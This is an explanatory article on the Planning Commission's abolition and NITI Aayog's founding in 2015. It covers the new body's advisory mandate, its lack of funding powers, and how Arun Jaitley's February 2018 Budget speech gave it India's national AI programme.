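# NITI Aayog's founding in 2015 and how it came to lead India's AI strategy

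## What was the Planning Commission, and why was it replaced?

NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India) is the Indian central government's advisory think tank, chaired by the Prime Minister. In the Union Budget speech of February 2018, the finance minister gave it the task of starting a national programme on artificial intelligence. It had replaced the Planning Commission in 2015. The Commission drew up India's Five-Year Plans from 1950 and strongly influenced how the central government's development money reached ministries and states.

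The Cabinet created the Planning Commission on 15 March 1950 by resolution, which needs no Act of Parliament. The Commission began work on 28 March, according to its own memoir (Planning Commission, 1954). The Standing Committee on Finance's *Planning Process* (2015), a parliamentary review of the planning system, includes the text of the resolution. The ministers explained that development schemes were suffering from poor coordination and a lack of precise figures on resources, while inflation left over from the war, food shortages and the arrival of several million displaced people strained the economy. They wanted planners who were free of day-to-day administration but close to the top of the government. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Prime Minister, chaired the Commission, as did his successors.

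On paper, the Commission only advised. Its duties were to assess the country's resources, draw up a plan for using them, and "propose the allocation of resources" for each stage of the plan. The central and state governments remained responsible for making decisions and carrying them out.

The First Five-Year Plan started in 1951. War with Pakistan in 1965, two years of drought and a devaluation interrupted the five-year plans, and the government used annual plans from 1966 to 1969. It did so again from 1990 to 1992. The first eight five-year plans emphasised public investment in basic and heavy industry. From the Ninth Plan of 1997, the planners moved towards indicative planning, in which the government sets targets and priorities and leaves more of the investment to the market. The Twelfth Plan was under way when the government replaced the Commission.

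Each plan began as an approach paper, based on growth projections for the next 15 to 20 years. The paper went to the full Commission, the Cabinet, the National Development Council and finally Parliament. The Prime Minister chaired the council, and the states' chief ministers sat on it. Palit's *Goodbye Planning, Welcome NITI* (2015) describes its meetings as largely ceremonial, because drafts reached the chief ministers in practically final form, with little room for major amendments.

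### Power over plan money

The Commission's influence came from the budget, which split all spending into "plan" and "non-plan". Officials first estimated non-plan spending, which covered commitments such as salaries, pensions and interest on debt. The remaining revenue, plus the year's planned borrowing, funded the plan, and the Commission divided this money among sectors and then among individual schemes. A ministry that wanted a new programme had to make its case to the Commission.

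The states received Plan money in several ways. Normal central assistance followed a formula and came without conditions. Other assistance paid for particular projects, and the Commission could award some of it as one-off grants at its discretion. Centrally sponsored schemes were programmes in fields such as health and education that the states ran and partly funded, with central and state shares ranging from 50:50 to 90:10. In 2013–14 the central government released Rs 2.10 lakh crore (2.1 trillion rupees) to the states through 66 of these schemes. Under a 75:25 scheme, a state had to contribute Rs 25 crore (250 million rupees) for every Rs 75 crore from the central government.

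Errol D'Souza, an economist at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, told the Standing Committee on Finance that states accepted money from the centre and then could not raise their matching share. M. Govinda Rao, a former member of the Finance Commission, added that the matching rules distorted state budgets, and that a state had to carry a scheme alone if the centre suddenly withdrew. N. C. Saxena, a former secretary of the Planning Commission, had found villages concentrating on new hand pumps while faulty ones went unrepaired, because construction counted as plan spending and repair did not.

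The Planning Commission also faced a constitutional objection. India's Constitution provides for a Finance Commission to recommend how the centre and the states share revenue. The Planning Commission had no basis in the Constitution, yet development grants and loans to the states depended in practice on its recommendations. P. V. Rajamannar, who headed the Finance Commission in the mid-1960s, already wanted a constitutional amendment to separate the work of the two commissions, but no such amendment followed.

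For a long time party ties softened the conflict. Congress governed both in Delhi and in the states, and Rao recalled that the two levels could settle disputes informally. That ended in the 1990s, when coalitions began to govern at the centre and regional parties won power in many states, the Deccan Herald recounted. By 2014 states and central departments deeply resented the Commission's control over funds, according to Rediff's *Why Modi wants to abolish the Planning Commission* (2014). The Commission's interventions had also angered Narendra Modi when he was chief minister of Gujarat, Dawn reported.

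### From April 2014 to January 2015

On 30 April 2014, shortly before leaving office, Modi's predecessor, Manmohan Singh, asked the Commission's members whether they were still using tools designed for a different era. The *NITI Aayog ebook* on Modi's website, narendramodi.in, later listed this among the earlier calls for change. But in the same remarks Singh said he was sure the Commission would continue to play a leading role in policy, and he did not ask for its abolition.

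Modi became Prime Minister on 26 May. Three days later the Independent Evaluation Office, a body attached to the Commission, submitted a report called *Reforming the Planning Commission*. The planning minister, Rao Inderjit Singh, summarised its advice for the lower house of Parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Report of Independent Evaluation Office* (2014). The office recommended that the Finance Commission divide central funds between the centre and the states, that a new department in the finance ministry allocate capital funds among the ministries, and that a "Reform and Solution Commission" serve as the government's think tank.

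That left nothing for the Planning Commission to do, and the evaluators proposed abolishing it, saying it had "defied attempts to reform it" (Millennium Post, *Waiting for a plan*). They repeated the constitutional objection (domain-b, *Scrapping of venerable Planning Commission on the cards*, 2014) and complained that Parliament had no oversight of the deputy chairman, whom the Prime Minister appointed (Rediff, 2014). Ajay Chhibber, who headed the evaluation office, called the Commission "a hindrance and not a help to India's development".

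On 13 August 2014, the Cabinet decided to replace the 1950 resolution that created the Planning Commission with a new one and left its contents to Modi. He announced the change in his Independence Day speech two days later. Chhibber said it signalled "a major shift" in economic planning (domain-b, *Plan panel to be scrapped, replaced by new body*, 2014).

The government held consultations after the announcement. It met experts and former members of the Commission on 26 August and received more than 4,000 public comments through its MyGov website. Sindhushree Khullar, the Commission's secretary, told the Standing Committee that people broadly agreed on a think tank with close ties to the states, but that she had found no consensus on whether it should allocate money. Modi met the chief ministers on 7 December, according to Herald Goa's *NITI Aayog replaces Planning Commission*, and the resolution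 creating NITI Aayog followed on 1 January 2015.

The Planning Commission formally ceased to exist on 1 January 2015, when the new resolution superseded the old one. Some accounts date its end to 13 or 17 August 2014, and Charan Singh (2015), in *Niti Aayog*, joked that it was declared dead in August and cremated in January. The official documents do not support an August date. On 5 December 2014, in the Lok Sabha's *Restructuring of Planning Commission* (2014), the planning minister still referred to "the present Planning Commission" and described the consultation as in progress.

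### The government's reasons

Ministers set out their case in paragraphs 2 to 11 of the new resolution (Cabinet Secretariat, 2015). They first argued that India had grown from an under-developed country into one of the world's largest economies, with industries and services operating on a global scale, and now needed a government that was an "enabler" rather than a "provider of first and last resort". They wanted the state to do less as a player in industry and concentrate on legislation, policy and regulation. Since many changes now came from markets and from events abroad, they argued, central planning should have a "diminished role" and a new definition.

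The ministers also wrote that the states did not want to be "mere appendages of the Centre" and sought a decisive say in economic policy. They argued that one-size-fits-all planning risked creating needless tension, and cited B. R. Ambedkar, the Constitution's chief architect, against centralising powers where uniformity is not clearly essential. They promised to replace the one-way flow of policy from centre to state with a continuing partnership, and to set up a think tank that would advise both.

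Much of the text (on the middle class, Indians abroad, villages, the environment) has little to do with the Commission and would fit almost any policy document. More surprisingly, the ministers never mention the Commission's power over funds in these paragraphs, though the evaluators and the states had put it near the centre of their complaints. The planning minister had come closer to the subject in his December answer to the Lok Sabha, where he said that the state had moved away from allocating resources by "command and control".

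In January 2015, finance minister Arun Jaitley told Ramesh, in *We will use every provision in the Constitution to push reforms*, that the Planning Commission had become "redundant". He said it had suited a command economy, which India no longer had. The states were at different stages of development, with different strengths and weaknesses, and he argued that a single approach to planning could not make the country competitive.

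Jaitley's description was somewhat out of date. The Commission had been moving towards indicative planning since the late 1990s. In June 2013 it had also proposed to merge 142 schemes for the states into 66, keep at least a tenth of each scheme's money flexible, and write separate guidelines for each state. Rao thought the merger changed little, because the 66 schemes contained so many sub-schemes. The complaint about uniform schemes therefore still applied in 2015, although the one about a command economy was mostly outdated.

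### The case for the Commission

The Commission's defenders accepted many of these faults but worried that nobody else in government would look at investment across all sectors and over decades. In *Planning is Dead. Long Live Planning!*, the economist Reddy (2022) argued that a market economy still needs such a view because what one state or industry does affects others, as with climate change. He expected the Commission's power over spending to pass to the finance ministry or the financial markets, which he thought even less transparent and accountable. Finance ministries, in his account, attend to short-run balances and neglect building a large, coherent programme of long-term investment. The government could have taken away the Commission's control of expenditure and kept the institution as a source of ideas.

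Y. K. Alagh, an economist and chancellor of the Central University of Gujarat, told the Standing Committee on Finance that China's planners had also turned to strategic long-term plans, but that the same body still allocated the resources. The committee concluded that roads, railways, ports, energy and water still needed central planning, and that leaving development to separate ministries could fragment policy.

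Poorer states had a more immediate stake in the Commission's future. D'Souza said it had spent 30 per cent of its funds outside the ordinary formula, on "special category" states such as those in the north-east, which needed grants more than loans. The Commission's transfers let poorer states spend more on development than their own revenues would have allowed. He warned that if ministries took over the money, each state would have to bargain separately with the health ministry and every other ministry, and the best negotiators would benefit most.

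Rathin Roy, director of the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, did not think that this required a Planning Commission. He told the committee that the states generally now managed their finances better than the centre did, and should get a larger share of taxes and depend less on grants. Other institutions, he said, could look after the special category states. The Fourteenth Finance Commission raised the states' share of central taxes from 32 to 42 per cent. Saxena thought it risky to rely on such transfers, because the formulas used 1971 population figures and so often worked against poorer states. Roy's answer is convincing for states with sound finances, but for the weakest states it depended on arrangements that did not yet exist.

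Other observers thought that little had changed except the name. Herald Goa expected NITI Aayog to do "more or less the same job", with the Prime Minister again as chairman and his nominee again as deputy. Palit counted ten people in the new team, compared with eleven in the old one, and they worked in the same building. Firstpost's *Spot the difference* saw no reason to expect a major difference in practice. NITI Aayog's legal basis was no stronger, since it also rests on a Cabinet resolution, which Rao called a "birth defect" of both bodies. Reddy doubted that even the think tank was new, because economists with views as far apart as Milton Friedman's and Joan Robinson's had taken part in debates under the old Commission.

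Reddy rejected the idea that replacing the Commission with NITI Aayog was a rebranding exercise, and the change in financial powers supports his view. The Commission's influence had depended on distributing plan money, which the Cabinet gave NITI Aayog no power to do. Saxena, who had worked inside the old system, expected that people would eventually stop listening to a body that could only give advice.

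## What was NITI Aayog set up to do, and what powers does it have?

NITI Aayog's main job was to give advice. In paragraph 11 of the 2015 resolution, which the Cabinet Secretariat published, ministers called it a "Think Tank of the government - a directional and policy dynamo". They wanted it to advise the central and state governments on strategy and technical questions, share practices that had worked in India or abroad, supply new ideas and help with specific problems.

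The ministers also wanted to separate the "strategy" of governance from its "process", but they defined neither word. They probably meant that NITI Aayog would work out where policy should go, while ministries and states would spend the money and run the programmes. The Planning Commission had combined the two roles. The rest of the resolution does not keep to this separation, since several of NITI Aayog's objectives concern carrying out programmes.

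### The thirteen objectives

Paragraph 12 contains thirteen objectives, lettered (a) to (m). They fall roughly into four groups.

| Subject | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Working with the states | Develop a shared vision of national priorities (a); foster cooperative federalism, in which the centre and the states make policy as partners (b); build up plans from village level (c) |
| Interests to protect | Bring national security into economic policy, on matters the government refers to it (d); pay special attention to people who may miss out on economic progress (e) |
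| Knowledge | Advise, and encourage partnerships with think tanks and universities (g); support innovation and entrepreneurship through a network of experts (h); keep a research and resource centre (j) |
| Programmes | Design long-term policy and programme frameworks (f); offer a platform for resolving issues between departments (i); monitor and evaluate programmes (k); focus on technology upgradation and capacity building (l); do other work that the national development agenda needs (m) |

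The resolution does not mention AI. The ministers wrote of a "technology revolution" and of giving young people work at the frontiers of science, but they did not single out any technology. Any claim by NITI Aayog to lead on AI therefore has to rest on the general objectives, mostly those about programmes.

Objective (f) fits a national AI strategy best, because it covers designing long-term policy frameworks, monitoring their progress and correcting them midway. Objective (i) is relevant because AI has uses in health, farming, education and transport, which belong to different ministries. NITI Aayog can bring those ministries together, but "offer a platform" does not give it the power to decide between them. Objective (k) covers evaluating programmes and identifying the resources they need, but not supplying those resources.

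Objective (l) seems closest to AI, but it covers technology upgradation only "for implementation of programmes and initiatives", which concerns better tools for government schemes more than policy for a new industry. These objectives give NITI Aayog good grounds for writing an AI strategy but weaker grounds for running an AI programme, unless the catch-all in (m) covers that.

In March 2015 the government copied NITI Aayog's objectives into the Allocation of Business Rules, which divide the central government's work among its ministries. The entry, included in NITI Aayog's *Self-Appraisal Form under Section 4(1)(b) of RTI Act, 2005*, also makes NITI Aayog "the successor in interest to the Planning Commission". The government can add to the entry's list of duties without passing a law. In January 2017 it gave NITI Aayog the added job of monitoring the money that ministries set aside for the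 Scheduled Castes and for tribal communities, two groups with a long history of disadvantage.

### Structure and office-holders

The Prime Minister chairs NITI Aayog. Its Governing Council, which sits under him, is made up of the states' chief ministers and the lieutenant governors of the union territories. He can convene regional councils for a limited period to deal with problems that affect several states, and can invite outside specialists.

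The full-time organisation has a vice-chairperson and full-time members, but the ministers did not fix the number of members. It can also have up to two part-time members from universities or research bodies and up to four government ministers as ex officio members. The chief executive serves a fixed term and has the rank of Secretary, the grade of the civil servant who heads a ministry. The Prime Minister appoints the vice-chairperson and the chief executive and picks the ex officio ministers. The states, which have seats on the Governing Council, have no say in who leads the organisation.

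The Governing Council first met on 8 February 2015. Planning minister Rao Inderjit Singh told the Lok Sabha that it had formed three groups of chief ministers, on centrally sponsored schemes, skills and the Swachh Bharat (Clean India) campaign. The group on schemes gave chief ministers a part in reforming programmes that states had long complained about.

The first vice-chairman was the economist Arvind Panagariya. Rajya Sabha's *Appointments in Niti Aayog* (2015), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, lists two full-time members under him: Bibek Debroy, another economist, and V. K. Saraswat, a former head of defence research. Arun Jaitley, the finance minister who later gave NITI Aayog the AI task, was one of four ministers who served as ex officio members. None of the four, nor the three other ministers Modi named as special invitees, held the information technology portfolio.

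When Jaitley announced the national programme on AI in February 2018, the economist Rajiv Kumar was vice-chairman and Amitabh Kant was chief executive. Suman Bery succeeded Kumar in 2022. In April 2026 the government replaced Bery with Ashok Lahiri, a former chief economic adviser, and in July it appointed Anurag Jain, a career civil servant, as chief executive for up to two years, according to ANI's *Centre Appoints Anurag Jain as NITI Aayog CEO* (2026). Both were in office in November 2026, alongside seven full-time members (IANS, *PM Modi to meet new NITI Aayog leadership today*, 2026). One of the seven, Abhay Karandikar, is a telecommunications specialist.

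### Legal standing and money

NITI Aayog has no founding statute, so a later Cabinet could replace it by resolution. The Ministry of Planning answers to Parliament for it, and Parliament approves its funding through that ministry's budget.

It also has no power to divide central funds among ministries or states (DNA 2017). In September 2017, Kant wrote to every state government to ask about money outside the regular budget that could pay for local development, such as mining funds and companies' spending on social causes (DNA 2017).

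Much of the Planning Commission's power over funds went to the finance ministry. Bhattacharjee writes in *Experts split on expanding Niti's role to oversee financial allocations* that the ministry's Department of Expenditure handles all financial negotiations with the states. NITI Aayog keeps a small role in the process. Its manual (NITI Aayog, 2025) makes one of its divisions responsible for sending the department recommendations on "Special Assistance" to states.

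The Finance Commission took over another part of the old funding role, because the rise in the states' tax share to 42 per cent gave them more money without conditions. Its grants for elected local bodies also rose, from Rs 87,519 crore in one five-year award to Rs 2.87 lakh crore in the next, according to an official statement on TaxTMI.

The states still receive a good deal of money with conditions attached, and they now deal with the central ministries over it. In 2025–26 NITI Aayog's evaluation office completed studies of 72 centrally sponsored schemes run by 21 ministries, according to the Standing Committee on Finance's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). Vijay Kelkar, who had chaired the previous Finance Commission, wrote in *Towards India's New Fiscal Federalism* (2019) that the new Finance Commission award had virtually eliminated conditional transfers through the Planning Commission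 and central schemes, but he overstated the change to the schemes.

NITI Aayog does have schemes of its own. The Ministry of Planning's budget for 2026–27 is Rs 1,232 crore, and about four-fifths of it is for schemes. They include:

- Rs 405 crore for the Atal Innovation Mission, which supports school workshops and start-up incubators
- Rs 488 crore for programmes in 112 underdeveloped districts and 513 smaller areas called blocks
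- Rs 100 crore for the State Support Mission, which helps states to set up their own think tanks
- Rs 4 crore for research with outside experts and institutions

This is a surprising budget for a think tank that was supposed to leave governing to others. In 2024–25 the ministry spent only Rs 283 crore of its original Rs 837 crore budget, partly because approvals came late and one scheme still had large unspent balances.

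### Is it toothless?

West Bengal's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, refused to attend the Governing Council's meeting in June 2019. She wrote to Modi that attending would be fruitless because NITI Aayog had no financial powers and could not support the states' plans.

Telangana's chief minister, K. Chandrashekar Rao, boycotted the council in 2022. His finance minister, T. Harish Rao, defended him and mentioned that NITI Aayog had recommended giving the state Rs 24,000 crore, according to The Hans India's *Harish faults NITI Aayog*. The finance ministry does not have to pay what NITI Aayog recommends. Harish Rao also alleged that the states' share of central funds had fallen from 42 to 29 per cent under Modi. The two figures are probably shares of different totals, since the 42 per cent excludes cesses and surcharges, which the centre does not have to share.

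Kelkar wanted to give NITI Aayog money again. He called for a think tank with "substantial financial muscle" in *Fiscal reforms in a federal framework* (2016) and expanded the argument in his 2019 lecture. He said India's states differ in the basic services they can afford and in the infrastructure they have built up over decades. Income per head in the most developed region is more than six times that in the least developed, while in rich federations the ratio rarely exceeds two.

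Kelkar then applied the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government needs as many policy instruments as it has goals. The Finance Commission could even out basic services, but narrowing the gap in infrastructure needed a separate instrument, and the government had abolished the one it had. He did not want the finance ministry to take over this work, because its main concern is stability in the short and medium term.

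His "NITI Aayog 2.0" would distribute annual grants worth 1.5 to 2 per cent of GDP, very roughly Rs 3 lakh crore at the time. A formula would determine each state's share, and states would have to meet conditions on results. Unlike the Planning Commission, the new body would not approve states' annual spending programmes or micromanage ministries. Its vice-chairman would have a standing invitation to the Cabinet Committee on Economic Affairs, where ministers take major economic decisions.

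Kelkar's evidence that the Planning Commission's grants worked is thin. He relied on research by Pinaki Chakraborty that found "conditional convergence" among the states, meaning that poorer states catch up after controlling for other differences between them. The grants may have contributed to this convergence, but the convergence alone does not show that they did.

In February 2019 Rajiv Kumar said that NITI Aayog was open to a role in allocating development funds and would discuss it with the Fifteenth Finance Commission (NDTV (2019)). He wanted some money for targeted infrastructure so that weaker states could catch up. Y. K. Alagh supported Kelkar's call for rules, telling the Press Trust of India that some chief ministers found the existing allocations arbitrary (Firstpost). But the government did not give NITI Aayog the power to allocate funds, and in 2026 the Ministry of Planning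 told the Standing Committee on Finance that NITI Aayog "does not allocate funds for the State".

The opposing argument is that states are freer partners when NITI Aayog's advice comes without money. A chief minister who does not depend on NITI Aayog for grants can reject its advice without losing money, so NITI Aayog has to persuade states by being useful. Kelkar's plan would weaken that freedom. He wanted grant conditions that discouraged populist subsidies, and cited free electricity as a harmful policy, so NITI Aayog would again be judging the states' choices. He also expected the Finance Commission to return the states to a smaller share of taxes to make room for the grants, so conditional money would replace some of their unconditional money.

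There is some evidence for this kind of partnership. By early 2026 nine states, including opposition-governed Punjab and Telangana, had published long-term development plans prepared with NITI Aayog's help. In June 2026 all 28 chief ministers took part in the Governing Council for the first time in eleven meetings, according to *Centre Appoints Anurag Jain as NITI Aayog CEO*. But attendance does not show that the council influenced policy. The argument also covers only the states' relations with NITI Aayog. States still have to negotiate with ministries over centrally sponsored schemes, and a weak NITI Aayog is of little help there.

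NITI Aayog cannot bind the ministries either. It has guidelines on the share of their scheme budgets that ministries should set aside for the Scheduled Castes, but the *NITI Aayog Mandate Report* on e-Utthaan, a government tracker, shows 11 departments falling short. The Ministry of Textiles, for example, allocated 15.9 per cent against a guideline of 16.6 per cent.

NITI Aayog has more influence over new schemes. Ministries send it their proposals for comment, and it sits on the Expenditure Finance Committee, the finance ministry's panel for examining large spending proposals before they go to the Cabinet. Its chief executive told the Standing Committee on Finance in February 2026 that it had no veto, but that after "a very strong negative note" departments were "very wary" of proceeding, because the Department of Expenditure would ask them to answer it. He was describing his own organisation's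 importance and gave no example of a scheme it had stopped. His account is still plausible, but a note has this effect only if the finance ministry takes it seriously. NITI Aayog lacks this advantage when it wants money for a large programme of its own, because that proposal has to pass the same committee.

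## How did NITI Aayog get the task of a national AI programme in February 2018?

When Arun Jaitley presented the Union Budget on 1 February 2018, other parts of the government were already working on AI. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry had gone furthest. On 24 August 2017 it had set up an AI Task Force under V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, to advise on using AI for economic growth and to suggest ideas for a new industrial policy.

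NITI Aayog was not a regular member of the Task Force. The ministry said only that it would seek participation from NITI Aayog, MeitY (the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology) and other departments, according to domain-b's *Govt sets up task force on tapping AI for economic transformation* (2017). MeitY did have a member, its additional secretary Ajay Kumar. In *The AI Task Force Report*, Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018) counted 18 members, 11 of them from AI research or industry, and criticised the lack of civil society members.

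Commerce minister Suresh Prabhu reviewed the preliminary recommendations with the Task Force in early January 2018, according to the press release in Tax Management India's *The Commerce & Industry Minister, Shri Suresh Prabhu chairs the Meeting* (2018). The Task Force submitted its report on 19 January. Kamakoti (2018) wrote in the lecture slides *Accelerating India's Economic Transformation* that the draft findings went to the Prime Minister's Office and key ministries at the end of January and that approval came in March. Jaitley spoke thirteen days after the Task Force submitted its report and seven weeks before the ministry released it on 21 March.

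The Task Force's main proposal was a National Artificial Intelligence Mission, an inter-ministerial agency to coordinate the government's AI work. The mission would choose projects, run competitions and challenge funds, and support centres of excellence. The Task Force wanted Rs 1,200 crore (12 billion rupees) for it over five years, which Kamakoti called "seed money". It also recommended data banks and exchanges with an ombudsman, technical standards, and an education strategy. It covered ten fields, including manufacturing, farming and national security.

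Hickok and colleagues welcomed the mission because the government's AI projects had been fragmented. They found the Task Force's list of relevant ministries for each of the ten fields less helpful, because the Task Force had left out the education ministry and said little about what each department would do.

MeitY had held a day-long workshop in January on AI in government. It then formed four committees to prepare a policy framework, with members from the IITs, the software industry and research. They covered:

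- platforms and data for AI
- national missions that could use AI in key sectors
- technological capabilities, skills, and research and development
- cybersecurity, safety, and legal and ethical issues

MeitY had formed the committees by 9 February 2018, when a senior official described them to the Press Trust of India (*IT Min forms 4 groups to deliberate on Artificial Intelligence*, Business Standard, 2018). That was eight days after the Budget, so the committees may not have existed when Jaitley spoke. The defence ministry also had a task force on AI and national security.

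### Paragraphs 108 and 109 of the Budget speech

Jaitley (2018) gave NITI Aayog the task in one sentence at the end of paragraph 108 of *Budget 2018-2019*. He said it would "initiate a national program to direct our efforts" in AI, including research and development of its applications. He had begun the paragraph with the digital technologies that were changing the world economy, among them machine learning, AI and 3D printing, and said that programmes such as Digital India and Start Up India would help the country become a "knowledge and digital society".

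Jaitley did not specify any funding, deadline or legal power, and he did not mention the Task Force or its proposed mission. "Initiate" meant that NITI Aayog had to start a programme, but not necessarily run it. "Direct our efforts" sounds stronger, since much of the existing effort belonged to ministries, but Jaitley did not say that they had to follow NITI Aayog's direction.

Jaitley was more specific about funding for other programmes in the speech. He announced Rs 1,290 crore for a bamboo mission, slightly more than the Task Force wanted for AI over five years, and Rs 60 crore to start a coalition on disaster-resilient infrastructure.

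Jaitley also gave NITI Aayog other tasks that day. In paragraph 14 he asked it to find a "fool-proof mechanism" for giving farmers an adequate price, and in paragraph 33 he asked it to find a way for tenant farmers to get credit. He told it to consult the state governments on both tasks, but did not set this condition for the AI programme.

In paragraph 109 of the Budget speech, Jaitley assigned some of the same work to the Department of Science and Technology. It would launch a Mission on Cyber Physical Systems, meaning systems that join computers to machinery and other physical equipment. The mission would support centres of excellence and invest in research, training and skills in AI, robotics, big data and several other fields. It originated separately from NITI Aayog's task, in a proposal in the government's Economic Survey shortly before the Budget, as FactorDaily recounted in June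 2018. Jaitley did not explain how the department's AI research would fit with NITI Aayog's programme.

He ended the paragraph by announcing a doubling of the allocation for Digital India to Rs 3,073 crore. This is the only sum in the two paragraphs, and it went to MeitY, which runs the programme.

The Lok Sabha's transcript of the sitting (2018) has the same sentence on NITI Aayog as the printed speech, but paragraph 109 is different. In the transcript, the science department's project appears as a "Mission on Cyber Space", and Jaitley doubles "their allocation" for Digital India, which makes MeitY's money look like the science department's.

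### How the sentence changed

Reporters began rewording the sentence within hours. Just after noon on Budget day, the news agency IANS put a new version in quotation marks in Business Standard's *Government to push research efforts in AI* (2018). This version said NITI Aayog would "establish" a programme to "direct research efforts in new-age technologies". It left out AI and limited the programme to research.

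In *IT Ministry constitutes committees on artificial intelligence*, an article for The Week, Vandana also quoted words that are not in the official text. In this version, NITI Aayog would establish a programme "to conduct research and development" in AI and other "technologies of the future", which would have been unusual work for a think tank without laboratories.

Other writers made the role sound bigger. The World Economic Forum's *India hopes to become an AI powerhouse, with inspiration from China* (2018), first published on the news site Quartz, said NITI Aayog would "spearhead" the programme. It presented the doubled Digital India budget as proof of the government's intent on AI. But NITI Aayog did not control that money, and Digital India also paid for ordinary online services such as hospital systems and soil health cards for farmers.

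Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, also interpreted the announcement broadly. On the day of the speech he tweeted that Jaitley had decided on "a whole of government approach in AI", according to Entrackr (2018). Jaitley had not used that phrase about AI, and he had just given the science department its own mission.

Four months later, Kant also changed the official wording. In his introduction to NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the finance minister had "mandated" the organisation to "establish the National Program on AI". The purpose was now to guide research and development in "new and emerging technologies". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, copied this account into its database of AI policies, under *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*.

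IANS, The Week and Kant all used "establish", and all three also mentioned new technologies more generally. They may have drawn on the same official summary of the Budget, though this is a guess. The choice of verb affects how much NITI Aayog could claim. An organisation can initiate a programme by writing a strategy and running a few pilot projects, but establishing a national programme suggests something permanent, with staff and a budget, and Jaitley had provided neither.

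### The secretaries' decision and the Kumar panel

On 8 February, a week after the Budget, the Committee of Secretaries asked NITI Aayog to draw up a "National Strategy Plan for AI" and to consult the ministries concerned, universities and the private sector. The committee brings together the top civil servants of several ministries to settle matters that cross ministries. In July 2018, C. R. Chaudhary, a junior commerce minister, disclosed the decision in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, which TaxTMI reproduced.

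The secretaries specified what NITI Aayog had to produce more clearly than Jaitley had, but they asked for less. They wanted a plan, and writing one fits the 2015 resolution more easily than running a programme does. They also required NITI Aayog to consult the other ministries, which gave those ministries a say.

When asked about finalising the National AI Mission, Chaudhary did not say whether the government had accepted it. He said the government had shared the Task Force's recommendations with various ministries, and then described the work of NITI Aayog and MeitY. Nearly six months after the Budget, there was therefore still no public decision on the commerce ministry's proposal. The secretaries had assigned the strategy to NITI Aayog before the Task Force's report was public.

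Without waiting for the plan, a MeitY official told the press about the four committees the day after the secretaries met, and said that the Budget had opened the way for a second phase of Digital India. One of the committees was to identify national missions in key sectors, which NITI Aayog would also have to do in its strategy.

In March, R. Shashank Reddy (2018), an analyst at the research centre Carnegie India and a member of the defence ministry's task force, argued in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* that the commerce ministry's Task Force and NITI Aayog were covering similar ground and risked duplicating work. He advised NITI Aayog to build the Task Force's recommendations into its own work. Kamakoti seems to have accepted the new arrangement. In June he told FactorDaily that there were "so many scattered efforts amongst institutions" and that NITI Aayog's work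 would consolidate the government's role.

The press also reported that a panel under Rajiv Kumar, NITI Aayog's vice-chairman, would write a roadmap for AI research and its applications and coordinate among the ministries. The government also planned incentives for start-ups and venture funds. Entrackr took the story from the Economic Times, which relied on an unnamed senior official. Entrackr asked NITI Aayog and Kant about the panel several times and got no reply.

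According to the same report, a preliminary meeting took place in January, before the Budget. Those present included NITI Aayog member V. K. Saraswat, the secretaries for biotechnology and for science and technology, and Kiran Karnik, a former head of the software industry's association. If the official was right, NITI Aayog was bringing departments together on AI before Jaitley asked it to.

Analytics India Magazine's *NITI Aayog To Release Landmark National Policy On Artificial Intelligence* drew on press reports in March to add that NITI Aayog would set goals for 2022, 2026 and 2030, and would use the budget of its Atal Innovation Mission to pay for projects chosen through competitions. That would have filled the gap that Jaitley left, but with money meant for other things.

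It is unclear how much the panel did. The acknowledgements in the strategy paper, published in June, list NITI Aayog's staff, the Wadhwani Institute for AI and companies such as Accenture, IBM and Intel, but do not mention Kumar's panel. The panel may have advised informally, or the staff may have done the work without it.

### Why a think tank?

Jaitley gave no reason for choosing NITI Aayog, nor did Chaudhary when he reported the secretaries' decision. Kant's introduction to the strategy paper comes closest to an official explanation. He wrote that AI could transform economies and that India needed to "strategise its approach". This explains why India wanted a strategy but not why a think tank should lead the work, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

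The simplest explanation is that NITI Aayog was already working on AI. It called a meeting on the subject, chaired by Kant, around the middle of 2017, according to FactorDaily, which interviewed Anna Roy, the official behind the strategy paper. The commerce ministry created its Task Force at about the same time, or possibly later. Over the following months, NITI Aayog met academics, government departments and technology companies, and asked whether India needed AI at all and where it might have the most effect. Kant wrote in June that it had been working with AI companies on farming and health projects since the start of 2018. After the Budget, an unnamed official told the press that it had been working on the subject "for a while".

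Nearly all of this evidence comes from people at NITI Aayog or from unnamed officials, and dates from after NITI Aayog had received the task. But the accounts are consistent with one another and with the reported January meeting, so Jaitley was probably formally recognising work already in progress. This does not explain why he passed over the commerce ministry, whose Task Force had by then produced a full report.

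NITI Aayog's experience with work that crossed ministries may have counted in its favour. Its *Annual Report 2017-18* (2018) describes several such jobs. In March 2016 Modi set up a committee, led by NITI Aayog's vice-chairman and including the health secretary, to consider reforms to the Medical Council of India, which regulated doctors. The committee drafted a bill to replace the council, and the Cabinet approved it. In the same month the Prime Minister's Office put Kant in charge of a committee on a new way of paying fertiliser subsidies, which the government tried out in 17 districts before extending it. Modi or his office gave NITI Aayog both tasks even though a ministry was already responsible for each subject.

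AI raised the same problem across many more ministries and also involved the states. Roy told FactorDaily that "without the states on board, we cannot implement anything", because health and education are state subjects. NITI Aayog had the chief ministers on its Governing Council, while MeitY and the commerce ministry had nothing comparable. This is a good argument for giving NITI Aayog the task, but Roy made it four months after the Budget, and Jaitley had not mentioned the states in connection with AI.

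The Task Force's mission would also have worked across ministries. NITI Aayog's advantage was that it already existed, while the mission needed a new organisation and Rs 1,200 crore. Choosing NITI Aayog may also have let the government avoid choosing between the commerce ministry and MeitY, though there is no report of a dispute between them.

Prime Minister Modi chaired NITI Aayog, which may also help explain the choice, though the evidence for this is weaker. His chairmanship gave NITI Aayog a standing with the ministries that its own powers did not, and his office had already used the body for other reforms. His office also received the Task Force's draft findings around the time of the Budget, so it probably knew of the alternative. But none of the accounts describes Modi's part in the decision.

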